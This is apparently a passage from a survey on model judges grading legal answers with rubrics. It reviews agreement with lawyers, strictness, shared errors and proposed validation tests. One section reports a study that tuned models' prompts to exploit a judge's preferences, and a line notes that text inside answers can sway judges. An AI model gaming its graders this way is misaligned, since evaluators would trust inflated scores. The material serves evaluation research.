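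### Generous judges and strict ones

Lee and colleagues compared how ten models from 2025 or earlier and the Korean lawyers scored 44 answers. On the total score, the GPT and Gemini models reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, Gemma-3-12B reached 0.53 and Gemma-3-4B reached 0.20. The lawyers reached 0.87 with each other. Agreement about the final order alone would give an alpha of about 0.9 (see the calculation in the section on human experts), so the better models must have disagreed with the lawyers about some of the orders or given noticeably more points for the issues.

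Gemini 2.0 Flash often credited an issue that the lawyers considered missing or wrongly decided, and rarely did the opposite. The researchers attribute this to the model accepting legal concepts that are similar to the correct ones but not the same. For example, ownership and possession are similar, but a tenant possesses a flat without owning it.

The instructions make this result more worrying. They required the judge model to be very strict about legal terms and named ownership and possession as a pair to keep apart, while the lawyers' guide set a loose standard for whether an answer covers an issue. The model was still more generous than the lawyers. Smaller models tended to be stricter than larger ones from the same family, and Lee and colleagues think this is why some smaller models agreed better with the lawyers. If so, a judge model can match lawyers more closely just by scoring more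 strictly, without understanding the law any better.

In a newer American study, the model judges were slightly too strict instead. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can research questions of US law using the web and a database of court decisions. Practising attorneys wrote the 413 questions and a rubric for each, with nine yes-or-no criteria on average. To choose a judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three models decide whether 45 answers met their criteria, 341 in all, and compared each model's decisions with those of the majority of the attorneys.

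| Judge | Agrees with the majority | Kappa | Wrongly "met" | Wrongly "unmet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

They chose GPT-5.4, although Gemini had a slightly higher kappa, because its wrong passes and wrong fails were almost equal in number and its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. This keeps the average score about right. But the attorneys had marked 67.7% of the criteria as met, so similar numbers of each error mean a higher error rate on the criteria they had failed. GPT-5.4 passed about 17% of those criteria, and Gemini only 9%. A law firm that mainly wants to catch bad research might reasonably prefer Gemini.

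The researchers also report that the judges were not lenient towards models from their own provider, because each judge agreed least with the attorneys on those models' answers. But lower agreement doesn't rule out leniency, since the judge's additional errors could have been scores that were too high or too low.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their model judges erred in opposite directions. The American study used newer judges and criteria that attorneys had written for this purpose, while the Korean study used issues that a model had extracted from court judgments.

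Differences in strictness can be large even when every judge applies the same rubric. For *LexRubric*, four judges scored the same models' answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Qwen3.6-27B (main judge) | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2% | 73.2% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 55.7% | 57.0% | 46.6% |
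| GPT-5.2 | 56.4% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 46.6% |

Kimi K2.6 scored these models 7 to 13 points lower than the main judge did. A claim that a model earns 75% of the points on a legal benchmark therefore means little without the name of the judge. The published comparison with human experts covers individual verdicts and rankings but not how high the scores are, so it doesn't show which judge's scores are closest to the right level.

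### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

In the same benchmark, three legal experts applied the rubrics to six models' answers to 50 questions. The main judge gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.36% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. Questions have 19 criteria on average, so the judge and an expert would disagree about roughly four per question. *LexRubric* does not report how often the experts disagreed with each other. The judge is as good as an expert if they also disagreed about four, but much worse if they disagreed about only one.

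The judge and the experts agreed better on the rankings of whole models. Kendall's tau between them averaged 0.80, which for six models means that they ordered an average of 13.5 of the 15 pairs the same way. Random errors mostly average out because each model's score rests on 12,337 verdicts. Even if a fifth of these were wrong at random, the share of criteria met would typically shift by only about 0.4 percentage points from one scoring to the next. Errors that consistently favour one model's way of writing would not average out.

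The main judge agreed much more closely with the three other judges than with the experts, at a tau of 0.97 to 0.99. But the two figures describe different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that models share a taste that experts don't. The judges ranked 18 models, including four that scored below 20%, which any sensible judge would rank below the others. In the published scores for the six models that the experts ranked, the other judges order 14, 15 and 15 of the 15 pairs as the main judge does. They still agree with it slightly more than the experts do, but the difference is one pair, and the judges' rankings used 649 questions while the experts' used 50.

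A single grading error matters more when one missed criterion fails the whole answer. Drozdov and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, because a lawyer cannot rely on research that leaves out the controlling case. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the attorneys passed. If these errors were spread evenly, a perfect answer to a question with nine criteria would pass only about 38% of the time (0.897⁹). But GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on the overall verdict for 39 of the 45 answers, so its errors probably fell mostly on answers that failed anyway.

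Six wrong results out of 45 are still too many to separate the best models. On the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77% (116 of the 208 test questions), three models share second place with 55.29% (115), and Gemini 4 Argon follows with 54.81% (114). At the error rate from the validation, about 28 of each model's 208 results would differ from the attorneys' view.

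### Comparing a judge with a fourth expert

Drozdov and colleagues report that all three model judges match or exceed the human baseline, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 compared with 0.64 for the attorneys. But the judges' kappa measures agreement with the majority of three attorneys, while the attorneys' kappa measures agreement between two individuals. The majority is easier to agree with because if one attorney overlooks a sentence, the other two outvote the mistake.

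The size of this advantage can be calculated from how often pairs of attorneys agreed, which was on 83.4% of the criteria. When three people split on a yes-or-no vote, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one of the three people disagrees with the majority. The average attorney therefore disagreed with the majority half as often as pairs disagreed with each other, and so agreed with it on 91.7% of the criteria, compared with 86.5 to 87.4% for the models. This comparison in turn favours the attorneys, because each of them helped to form the majority.

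The fairest comparison would be between the model judges and a fourth attorney whose vote didn't count toward the majority. If the three attorneys were equally good and made mistakes independently, each was right about 91% of the time and the majority about 98% of the time. A fourth attorney of the same quality would then agree with the majority on about 89% of the criteria, which is close to but no lower than the model judges' agreement. On whole answers, GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.710 was slightly below the attorneys' 0.735, even though the model was probably held to the easier standard there too.

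This calculation relies on the caption of the paper's results table, which explicitly describes the 83.4% as agreement between pairs of attorneys. Nagl also reads it as agreement between attorneys. The paper's text, however, describes it as agreement with the majority. If the text were right, the judges would have outperformed the attorneys outright.

The comparison can also make the judge look worse than it is. Shi and colleagues had three experts score answers to at least a tenth of PLawBench's questions and tested three models from late 2025 as judges. The table shows how the judges' scores correlated with the experts'.

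| Judge | Case analysis | Document drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The researchers chose Gemini 3 Pro because it did well on all three tasks. GPT-5.1 was just as good at case analysis and about as good at drafting, but much worse at consultation, where an answer earns points by asking clients about facts they left out. So a judge that works for one kind of legal task may be a poor choice for another. However, the benchmark has only 60 consultation questions and 40 drafting questions, so a tenth could mean six consultation questions and four drafting questions.

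Nagl lists a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 between one expert and the experts' mean, and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.72 to 0.86 is slightly lower. The comparison favors the experts if the mean includes the expert's own score, because that score is then partly compared with itself. In that case, the figures would imply that two experts correlate at only about 0.56 to 0.66, and that a fourth expert would correlate with the mean of the other three at about 0.66 to 0.75. Gemini would do at least as well as that fourth expert.

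The German exam solutions allow the same calculation with fewer guesses, because Nagl and colleagues published the reliability of one reviewer (0.63) and of the average of three (0.84). A fourth reviewer should correlate with the average of the other three at about

√(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73

GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.76. With only 45 solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.86, so the judge is in the same range as another reviewer but could be somewhat better or worse. On whether a solution passed or failed, its kappa with the human average was 0.60.

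A model judge that does as well as a fourth expert in such a test can't quite replace several experts, because if one model grades every answer, its quirks affect all the scores in the same way, as if one lawyer had graded the whole dataset.

### Whether the rubric helps the judge

A model's grades might match experts' grades because of the model's own legal knowledge, with little help from the rubric. Researchers can test this by having the same model grade the same answers with and without the rubric.

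GradeLegal, a 2026 study by Al Zubaer and colleagues that Nagl reviews, had GPT-5 grade German law exams. The scripts were 71 take-home solutions in criminal law and 16 from a timed mock exam in public law. The researchers gave GPT-5 a sample solution, a grading scheme with points, both or neither. They measured its agreement with the human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. With neither document, GPT-5 reached 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With both, it reached 0.60 and 0.91. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution.

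The scheme probably helped more because it shows what each part of the answer is worth. A grader with only a sample solution has to guess the weights, so it can recognise every mistake and still arrive at a different grade.

But the same documents lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a later version of the same model. The reason is unclear, and researchers should test their own judge with and without the rubric before relying on it. The public-law figure also comes from only 16 scripts, so the measured agreement of 0.91 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.97.

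Cope and colleagues' study of American law-school finals has a larger sample. According to Nagl, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. The correlations with the rubric are higher than a second professor would probably reach without one, since two professors' grades correlated at only about 0.58 in the study from the 1960s. But the professor who wrote the rubric also gave the grades, so GPT-5 had a written description of the standard it had to reproduce. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 grades better than a professor.

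When the researchers reviewed the scripts on which the professor's and the model's grades differed most, they found mistakes by both. On the one question that a professor regraded, the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Nagl reports a similar result from the Munich experiment by Strecker and colleagues, in which models also graded the mock exam. With the points scheme, the models' grades were mostly closer to the instructor's but clustered in a narrow range. GradeLegal's public-law scripts appear to come from this exam, so the two studies are not independent. The clearest evidence against rubrics comes from JudgmentBench, where GPT-5.4 agreed less with the lawyers' rankings when it used a rubric than when it compared answers in pairs.

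A good rubric for the specific task seems to help most model judges considerably. Nagl calls task-specific content the most effective way to increase agreement with human graders. That may be true among the methods tested so far, but the evidence from law comes from a handful of exams, mostly with GPT-5 as the judge.

### Grading with a reference answer

Many experts already have a model solution and would rather not write a rubric as well. A judge model can grade against the solution directly, which is much better than grading with neither. Nagl cites research in which judges without a reference agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. When open-weight models graded German take-home solutions in criminal law without a solution or a rubric, their grades barely correlated with the human grades.

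LEXam, a benchmark built from 340 law exams, mostly Swiss, gives its judge model the professor's reference answer. It checks the judge with the "alternative annotator test", which avoids the problem with majorities. The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model's scores are about as close to the remaining experts' scores as the omitted expert's are. LEXam's judge passed against three experts. However, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.49 on the quadratic weighted kappa, and the test is easier to pass when the experts agree less.

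A reference answer causes the most trouble when a candidate takes a different path, as it did in the German study by Nagl and colleagues. Kaya had good reasons to deny that Ms Weber is a consumer, but a judge model that compares Kaya's answer with the reference finds a different result and no discussion of the deadline.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, addresses this in the instructions. Its judges align the answer with the reference section by section, and should credit a deviation only if it is legally sound. That rule is right, but the reference doesn't help the judge apply it to Kaya's argument, which it does not discuss. The judge has to decide the legal question itself, as it would without a reference, and will probably do well only on questions it could have solved alone. If an expert adds Kaya's path to the rubric, the judge no longer has to make this decision.

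*GPBam* also has three open-weight models from different developers grade every essay independently. It cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best single model. Pooling models costs far less than averaging several human graders, but neither method can correct a mistake that all the graders make, such as treating every unexpected line of reasoning as an error.

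### Grading without any reference

LeMAJ splits an answer into "legal data points", and a model checks each point against the source material, so the method needs no expert solution. This would suit a question about a contract, where the text shows whether the answer is right. It is less suited to a legal opinion, where the dispute is about what the facts mean in law.

According to Nagl, LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated with legal experts' scores at 0.26 on the researchers' own data and at 0.70 on questions from LegalBench. A judge that followed general instructions to rate correctness, without splitting the answer, reached only 0.02 to 0.08. Splitting the answer therefore helps a great deal, but 0.26 is still far too low for grading single answers, and the gap between the results on the two datasets makes it hard to predict how well the method would work on a third.

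The answer that omits the invoice in Ms Weber's case is hard to mark down because it splits into two correct points: a consumer may cancel within 14 days, and Weber may cancel. To lower the score, the judge has to detect the omission without help and decide how much it matters.

### Which claims of human-level scoring hold up

The table lists the validations. Its figures for GradeLegal, Cope and colleagues, LEXam and LeMAJ come from Nagl's review, as do the human figures for PLawBench.

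| Study | What the judge scored | Human reference | Judge's agreement | Humans' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (LEGIT) | total score, 44 answers | licensed lawyers | alpha 0.62–0.74 (GPT and Gemini models) | alpha 0.87 between two groups |
| *LexRubric* | single criteria, 50 questions | each of three experts | 79%, kappa 0.59 (Qwen3.6-27B) | not reported |
| Shi and colleagues (PLawBench) | answers to at least 10% of questions | three experts | correlation 0.72–0.86 (Gemini 3 Pro) | correlation 0.84–0.88, one expert with the mean |
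| Drozdov and colleagues | 341 single criteria | majority of three attorneys | kappa 0.71–0.73 (three models) | kappa 0.64 between attorneys |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 45 whole answers | majority of three attorneys | kappa 0.71 (GPT-5.4) | kappa 0.74 |
| GradeLegal, criminal law | grades, 71 scripts | assistants' grades | weighted kappa 0.60 (GPT-5) | not reported |
| GradeLegal, public law | grades, 16 scripts | instructor's grades | weighted kappa 0.91 (GPT-5) | weighted kappa 0.91, instructor with assistants |
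| Cope and colleagues | grades, 205 scripts | the professor's grades | correlation 0.78–0.93 (GPT-5) | one regraded question |
| LEXam | model answers to exam questions | three experts | passes the alternative annotator test | weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Nagl and colleagues (BenGER) | total score, 45 solutions | mean of three reviewers | correlation 0.76 (GPT-5.4-mini) | intraclass correlation 0.63 for one reviewer |
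| LeMAJ | correctness of model answers | legal experts | correlation 0.26 and 0.70 | agreement 0.77, or 0.88 with data points |

There is no good evidence here that models apply rubrics better than lawyers do. That claim rests mainly on the comparison between a majority and individual attorneys. A more modest claim, that a model judge agrees with a group of experts about as well as one more expert would, holds for total scores on the German exam solutions and probably on PLawBench. On American legal research, GPT-5.4 falls short of that standard by perhaps two percentage points. GradeLegal's public-law result points the same way, but it comes from only 16 scripts. LEXam's judge passed a fair but undemanding test.

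The models used as judges in the Korean study fell clearly short of the lawyers, but they all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. For GradeLegal's criminal-law scripts, *LexRubric* and the American finals, the published figures don't show whether a model can apply the rubric as well as an expert. *LexRubric*'s team could probably find this out for their benchmark from data they already have, because three experts applied the same criteria to the same answers.

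## How automated scoring fails and how to test for it

A model judge can agree closely with experts on one exam and disagree sharply with them on another. In the clearest failure, from the 2025 Polish study mentioned earlier, a model judge gave high marks to judgments that an exam committee had failed. Newer studies have found less obvious problems, such as different judges making the same mistakes. Researchers can test for most of these problems before relying on a judge, but no single test finds them all.

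### Three failed judgments with high marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Its membership exam includes drafting a judgment. To pass, candidates need 50 out of 100 points and must not make any cardinal errors. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take this exam, and the official committee graded the results. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also graded them, using the official criteria and a twelve-point solution to the case.

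| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik 2.6: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic of the reasoning (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
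| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

In the exam case, a public authority rejected a company's bid because one document was incomplete. According to the solution, the authority should first have asked for the missing part under Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law. Bielik, a small Polish model, relied on the ban on later additions in Article 107(3) and missed the main issue. GPT-4o identified this decisive error when grading the answer, but called it a "minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 points out of 30.

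GPT-4o missed other errors. The committee criticised how all three judgments allocated the costs. GPT-4o listed faults in each judgment but never mentioned costs, although the solution states the exact amount and who must pay it. Claude had cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4o described its provisions as "correctly referenced". Bielik's judgment had no signatures and was dated before the appeal, yet it got 15 of 20 points for its construction. Most of the faults that GPT-4o did list concern headings, long sentences or a lack of detail.

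GPT-4o and the committee almost agreed on the language of the two larger models. Committee members said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and GPT-4o's scores resemble that first impression.

GPT-4o graded only three answers to one case. This is enough to show that a model grader may not properly use a correct solution it has been given, but not how often this happens or whether newer models would do the same. Karp and colleagues also did not have GPT-4o grade judgments by successful human candidates, so it is unclear whether it would have scored those higher. The committee knew that the judgments came from AI, which may have made it stricter. Its members deny this, and strictness alone would hardly explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

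The grading instructions probably contributed. They mentioned neither the pass mark nor cardinal errors, and they treated legal provisions as a single criterion worth 30 points, so GPT-4o had to decide how many points to deduct for a wrong article. An expert could have turned the solution into twelve yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the judgment orders the authority to pay 18,760 zlotys in costs. GPT-4o would then have had to answer that question, though it might still have been wrong.

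### Judges that agree with one another

Pooling several judges can't correct a mistake that they all make, and judges do seem to share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings on each of seven datasets from outside law, all rated on ordered levels. The researchers also collected the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the possible verdicts and writes no text. On those cases, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent.

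Some of these "errors" may not be mistakes, because an error here is any verdict that differs from the human rating. Several people rated the answers in 72 of the 84 cases, and they disagreed with each other in 62 of those. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions did not mention.

This makes it risky to validate a judge only against other judges. For *Magis-Bench*, the benchmark of Brazilian magistrate exams, Nagl lists an agreement of 0.98 (Kendall's W) between the judges but no comparison with human graders. With agreement this high, the ranking of models hardly depends on which of these judges the researchers choose, but an examiner might still rank the models differently. The judges in *LexRubric* also ranked models almost identically, yet they differed widely in strictness.

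Researchers can also raise agreement between judges without improving their agreement with experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, apply rubrics from outside law. Han and Kim then had Claude Opus 5.5 reword the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with each other (alpha) by 0.069 but did not measurably change their agreement with human experts. Rewording the same number of other parts had almost no effect on alpha, so the method had found the passages that the judges read differently. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

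A likely explanation is that the model reworded the criteria without enough information about what the experts had meant. In Ms Weber's case, a model might change "discusses the invoice" to "mentions the invoice". All the judges would then agree, but they would be applying a weaker requirement than the expert intended. Disagreement between judges is an easy way to find unclear criteria, but the expert who wrote the criteria should reword them.

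### Scores that change between runs and versions

A judge can also give different verdicts when it scores the same answer twice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 verdicts, and only 71 stayed the same. Consistency varies widely between judges. In Han and Kim's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost the same scores every time, while GPT-6 Luna's scores changed the most.

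A model judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models released up to April 2026, mostly by having them choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent when it repeated a comparison. But when the researchers presented each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would have chosen it about half the time. A judge's quality also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on one set of comparisons and twentieth on another.

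Updates can change a judge's strictness too. Nagl cites a study of essay scoring in which updates shifted scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. On the German scale of 18 points, that would be 2.4 points, enough to fail a script that deserves a 6. If a benchmark scored one model in January and another in June, such a shift could look like progress. Researchers can guard against this by requesting a fixed version of the judge and regrading the same few answers from time to time. If the provider withdraws that version, researchers need to rescore all the earlier answers with the new one.

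### Right answers with the wrong authority

A judge that mainly checks conclusions will reward answers that reach the right result on the wrong legal basis. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, measured how common such answers are. Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6 Flash answered 238 multiple-choice questions from the Taiwanese bar exam and explained their reasoning. The models usually cited statutes without being asked, and a program compared their citations with the provision that governs each question. In criminal law, the models chose the right option without citing the governing provision in 24 to 42% of responses, depending on the model, and cited it but chose the wrong option in another 15 to 22%.

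Some of the correct responses cited nothing, and others may have cited another relevant provision. Still, the citations seem only loosely connected to the answers. For the civil-law questions, Liao told the models that they could leave out an article number if they were unsure. Three of the four models then cited articles in about 5% of responses, down from 71–90%, while their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

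Liao did not test a rubric judge. The mismatch may also be smaller in essays, because a model can sometimes find the right multiple-choice option by elimination. The Polish exam is more direct evidence that a judge can overlook the problem. A separate criterion for authority should help if the expert lists every acceptable provision. The expert should also decide how to score an answer that cites the right article among several wrong ones, because in Liao's data most responses that cited the governing provision also cited others.

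### Answers tuned to one judge

Developers can also adapt a model to the preferences of one judge. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from LEXam, the benchmark of mostly Swiss law exams. A judge scored a model's answers, and the model then rewrote its own instructions to fix the weaknesses in low-scoring answers. After six rounds, the researchers tested the best instructions on 2,541 new questions. They repeated the experiment with four models and two judges, the lenient Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3.

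When the same judge graded the new answers, scores rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. Instructions tuned to the strict judge helped less when the lenient judge graded. For gpt-oss-120b, for example, the gain fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points. Some of these instructions were oddly specific, such as a warning not to discuss certain articles of the Swiss Criminal Code in a defamation case. Instructions tuned to the lenient judge carried over better to the other judge. For three of the four models, they raised the strict judge's scores more than the instructions tuned to that judge did.

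Elganayni and colleagues therefore recommend tuning with lenient judges. Two judges are too few to establish this, because they differ in more than strictness. It is also unclear how much the legal analysis improved. The researchers read the ten answers with the largest gains and found them better, but these are weak evidence of the average improvement. A developer who tunes a model with one judge should test it with another or, preferably, with expert grades.

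Text inside an answer can also influence a model judge's score, as Nagl reports.

### A test procedure

In his October 2026 survey, Nagl proposes seven safeguards for a rubric judge. The first is a task-specific rubric that credits arguments, and the last is a record of the rubric, the judge version, the prompts and every change a person makes to a grade. The other five are checks that researchers can carry out in the order below. Each has some support in law or other fields, but nobody has tested the combination. Nagl works on rubric judges and acknowledges that this may bias his reading of the evidence.

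The cheapest check uses answers whose scores are known in advance. For Weber's rubric of 10 points, these could be the following.

| Test answer | Expected score |
|---|---|
| an empty page | 0 |
| a good answer to a question about a tenant's deposit | 0 |
| a copy of the facts of Weber's case | 0 |
| the reference answer | 10 |
| the answer that skips the invoice, plus two pages on the history of consumer law | 3, as without the extra pages |
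| the reference answer without its comparison of the flat and the invoice | 6 |

Testers should pad a mediocre answer, because a perfect score can't rise. Padding may be less of a problem than it used to be. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference was about 0.01 or less. But those judges compared pairs of general answers, and a judge with a legal rubric may react differently.

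The last row of the table is the most informative. Before the Polish exam, the researchers could have run a similar test on GPT-4o by taking a good judgment, replacing Article 107(2) with Article 107(3), and making the wrong party pay the costs. If GPT-4o had still given the judgment 85 points, they would have known not to trust its scores.

These tests cover only the faults that someone thought of, which should include the alternative paths and follow-on errors described earlier. The tests are also usually few. A judge that scores all 20 test answers correctly may still get up to 14% of similar answers wrong (at 95% confidence).

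### Quotes that a program can check

The judge should quote the passage that earned each point it awards, and a program can check that the passage is in the answer. If it isn't, the judge has made a mistake, and the candidate should not lose points for that mistake. The software can run the judge again or send the answer to an expert.

The program can't tell whether a quoted passage deserves the points. A judge might award 4 points for weighing the flat against the invoice and quote "Weber uses the machine in her flat". The quote is genuine, but it only states a fact about the flat, without weighing it against the invoice. The judge might also quote a rule that the candidate stated only to reject. And if the judge wrongly decides that an argument is missing, there is no quote for the program to check.

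Checking quotes would not have exposed Claude's invented articles either, because they did appear in its judgment. To catch them, a program would have to compare every cited article with the statute, much as Liao's program compared citations with the governing provision. This would find articles that do not exist but miss real ones that are irrelevant to the case.

### Repeated runs with the variance split by source

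Next, the researchers have at least two judges score the same answers several times and calculate how much of the variance in scores comes from the answers, the judges and the runs. Suppose differences in answer quality contribute 9 to the variance, judges' disagreements about particular answers contribute 4, and changes between runs contribute 1. Answer quality then accounts for 9/14 = 64% of the variance in single scores.

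The researchers can use this to decide how to improve the scores. Averaging four runs of the same judge cuts the run variance to 1/4, which raises the share to 9/(9 + 4 + 0.25) = 68%. Averaging two runs from each of two judges also halves the judge variance, which raises the share to 9/(9 + 2 + 0.25) = 80% at about the same cost. If they also try two versions of the rubric, they can see how much the wording affects the scores.

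However, this calculation treats errors that all the judges share as real differences between the answers. If every judge accepts an invented article, the answer scores higher than it should. A faulty rubric can likewise produce the same wrong score on every run.

### Blind expert grades on separate tasks

To find shared errors, the researchers need experts to grade a sample of answers independently and without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers should also adjust the judge on some tasks and test it on others. Otherwise, they might add an instruction such as "do not accept a mere mention of the invoice" after seeing some answers to Weber's case. The judge would then score other answers to that case more accurately, but would be no better at scoring answers to a new case.

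Nagl distinguishes changing the judge's prompt, which can help the judge apply the expert's standard, from fitting the points to human grades, which changes the standard itself. For example, if good students usually mention the invoice, a program might assign many points to the mention, although only the argument about the invoice deserves them. An expert should therefore approve any new weights.

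Comparing an automated judge's scores with experts' scores can't show that the experts are right, and the result applies only to the kind of task and the version of the judge tested. Researchers have to repeat the comparison after an update to the judge.

### The alternative annotator test

The comparison also needs a fair standard. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the test that LEXam's judge passed. The test checks whether the judge matches the experts as well as one of them matches the rest. In a simplified example, three experts and a judge give each of four answers a score out of 10.

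| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Expert B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Expert C | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Judge | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

With expert B left out, the averages of A's and C's scores are 7.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 1.5. B's scores each differ from these averages by 1.5 points, while the judge's differ by 1.0 point on average. Repeating this for the other experts gives the following distances.

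| Expert left out | Expert's distance from the other two | Judge's distance from the same two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.13 | 0.38 |

The judge does better than B and C but worse than A, so it could plausibly replace one of these experts. With only four answers, this result could easily be luck, so the real test uses more answers and a statistical test.

The example also shows why the test is easier to pass when the experts agree less. If they graded at random, a judge that gave every answer a 5 would usually be closer to the average of two experts than the third expert would be, so it would pass. Researchers should therefore report the experts' level of agreement along with the test result.

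The original test also requires the same experts to grade every answer, which is expensive in law. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) is a variant without this requirement. It draws several human grades for each answer, replaces one of them with the judge's, and checks whether the graders agree less. About 100 answers are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task. The variant would suit projects like JudgmentBench, in which lawyers rarely graded the same answers, but some answers would still need more than one human grade.

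### Sending doubtful answers to an expert

Even a judge that passes all these tests will sometimes be wrong, so the last step is to decide which answers an expert should see. Besides answers that take an unforeseen path, Nagl would refer those that contradict themselves or come close to the pass mark, as well as those with a criterion the judge could not apply or a quote the program did not find. The expert should form a view before seeing the judge's score. In a German state exam, the examiner has to read every script anyway, so referral only shows where to look more closely.

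Referral works only if something about the answer or its score raises doubt. GPT-4o's scores for the Polish judgments were at least 35 points above the pass mark, and a second judge might well have repeated GPT-4o's mistakes. Researchers should therefore also send experts a random sample of the answers that raise no doubt. If the judge has badly misgraded 5% of those, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. No one yet knows how often examiners notice when a judge is confidently wrong.

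Referral can also use up much of the time the judge was supposed to save. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the combined grading to be as accurate as human grading.

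## Generating rubrics by model for large datasets, and training on them

Each usable *LexRubric* question cost $237. At that rate, expert rubrics for LEGIT's 24,406 cases would have cost about $5.8 million. Lee and colleagues avoided most of this expense by having a model take the rubrics from court judgments, so the model only has to restate the judge's analysis, not solve the case itself. A model can also take rubrics from solutions to past exams. Outside law, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark with 21,400 research questions that takes some of its criteria from survey articles by experts.

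### From a judgment to a rubric

Gemini 2.0 Flash did all the extraction for LEGIT. It started with the facts, which become the question that other models must answer. Korean judgments have a section for facts, but it often leaves out circumstantial evidence, so the model listed each event from the whole judgment in a simple sentence. It could include only events the judge accepted as having happened. In a second request, it turned the list into a neutral description, without words such as "merely" that might give away the result.

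Next, the model received the judgment and three worked examples, then wrote the issue tree. If the parties discussed one issue in several places, the model had to merge those passages.

The model then corrected its own tree in a second pass, using a list of mistakes that Lee and colleagues had often seen in the first. It replaced phrases like "as examined above" with the text they referred to, added counterarguments that appeared much later in the judgment, and deleted issues that contained only a statute. It also had to reduce each conclusion to the court's decision, without the reasons.

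That last instruction explains why, as mentioned earlier, an answer can earn full points for an issue while giving a bad reason. In Ms Weber's case, a court might reason that she is a consumer because her use of the vacuum cleaner in the flat outweighs the name on the invoice. The tree would include only "Weber is a consumer". The model could have turned the court's reason into another criterion, but an expert would then have to decide which other reasons deserve the same credit.

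Finally, the researchers checked 300 test cases by hand and fixed the errors they found. They left the other 24,106 cases, which were for training, as the model had written them.

### What the filter excludes

Lee and colleagues had already used the filter mentioned earlier to remove cases that depend on the judge's discretion. They kept only civil and administrative cases, which excluded criminal sentencing. They also dropped every judgment that contained any of four terms chosen by a lawyer: "compensation for damages", "negligence rate", "liability rate" and "compensation for pain and suffering".

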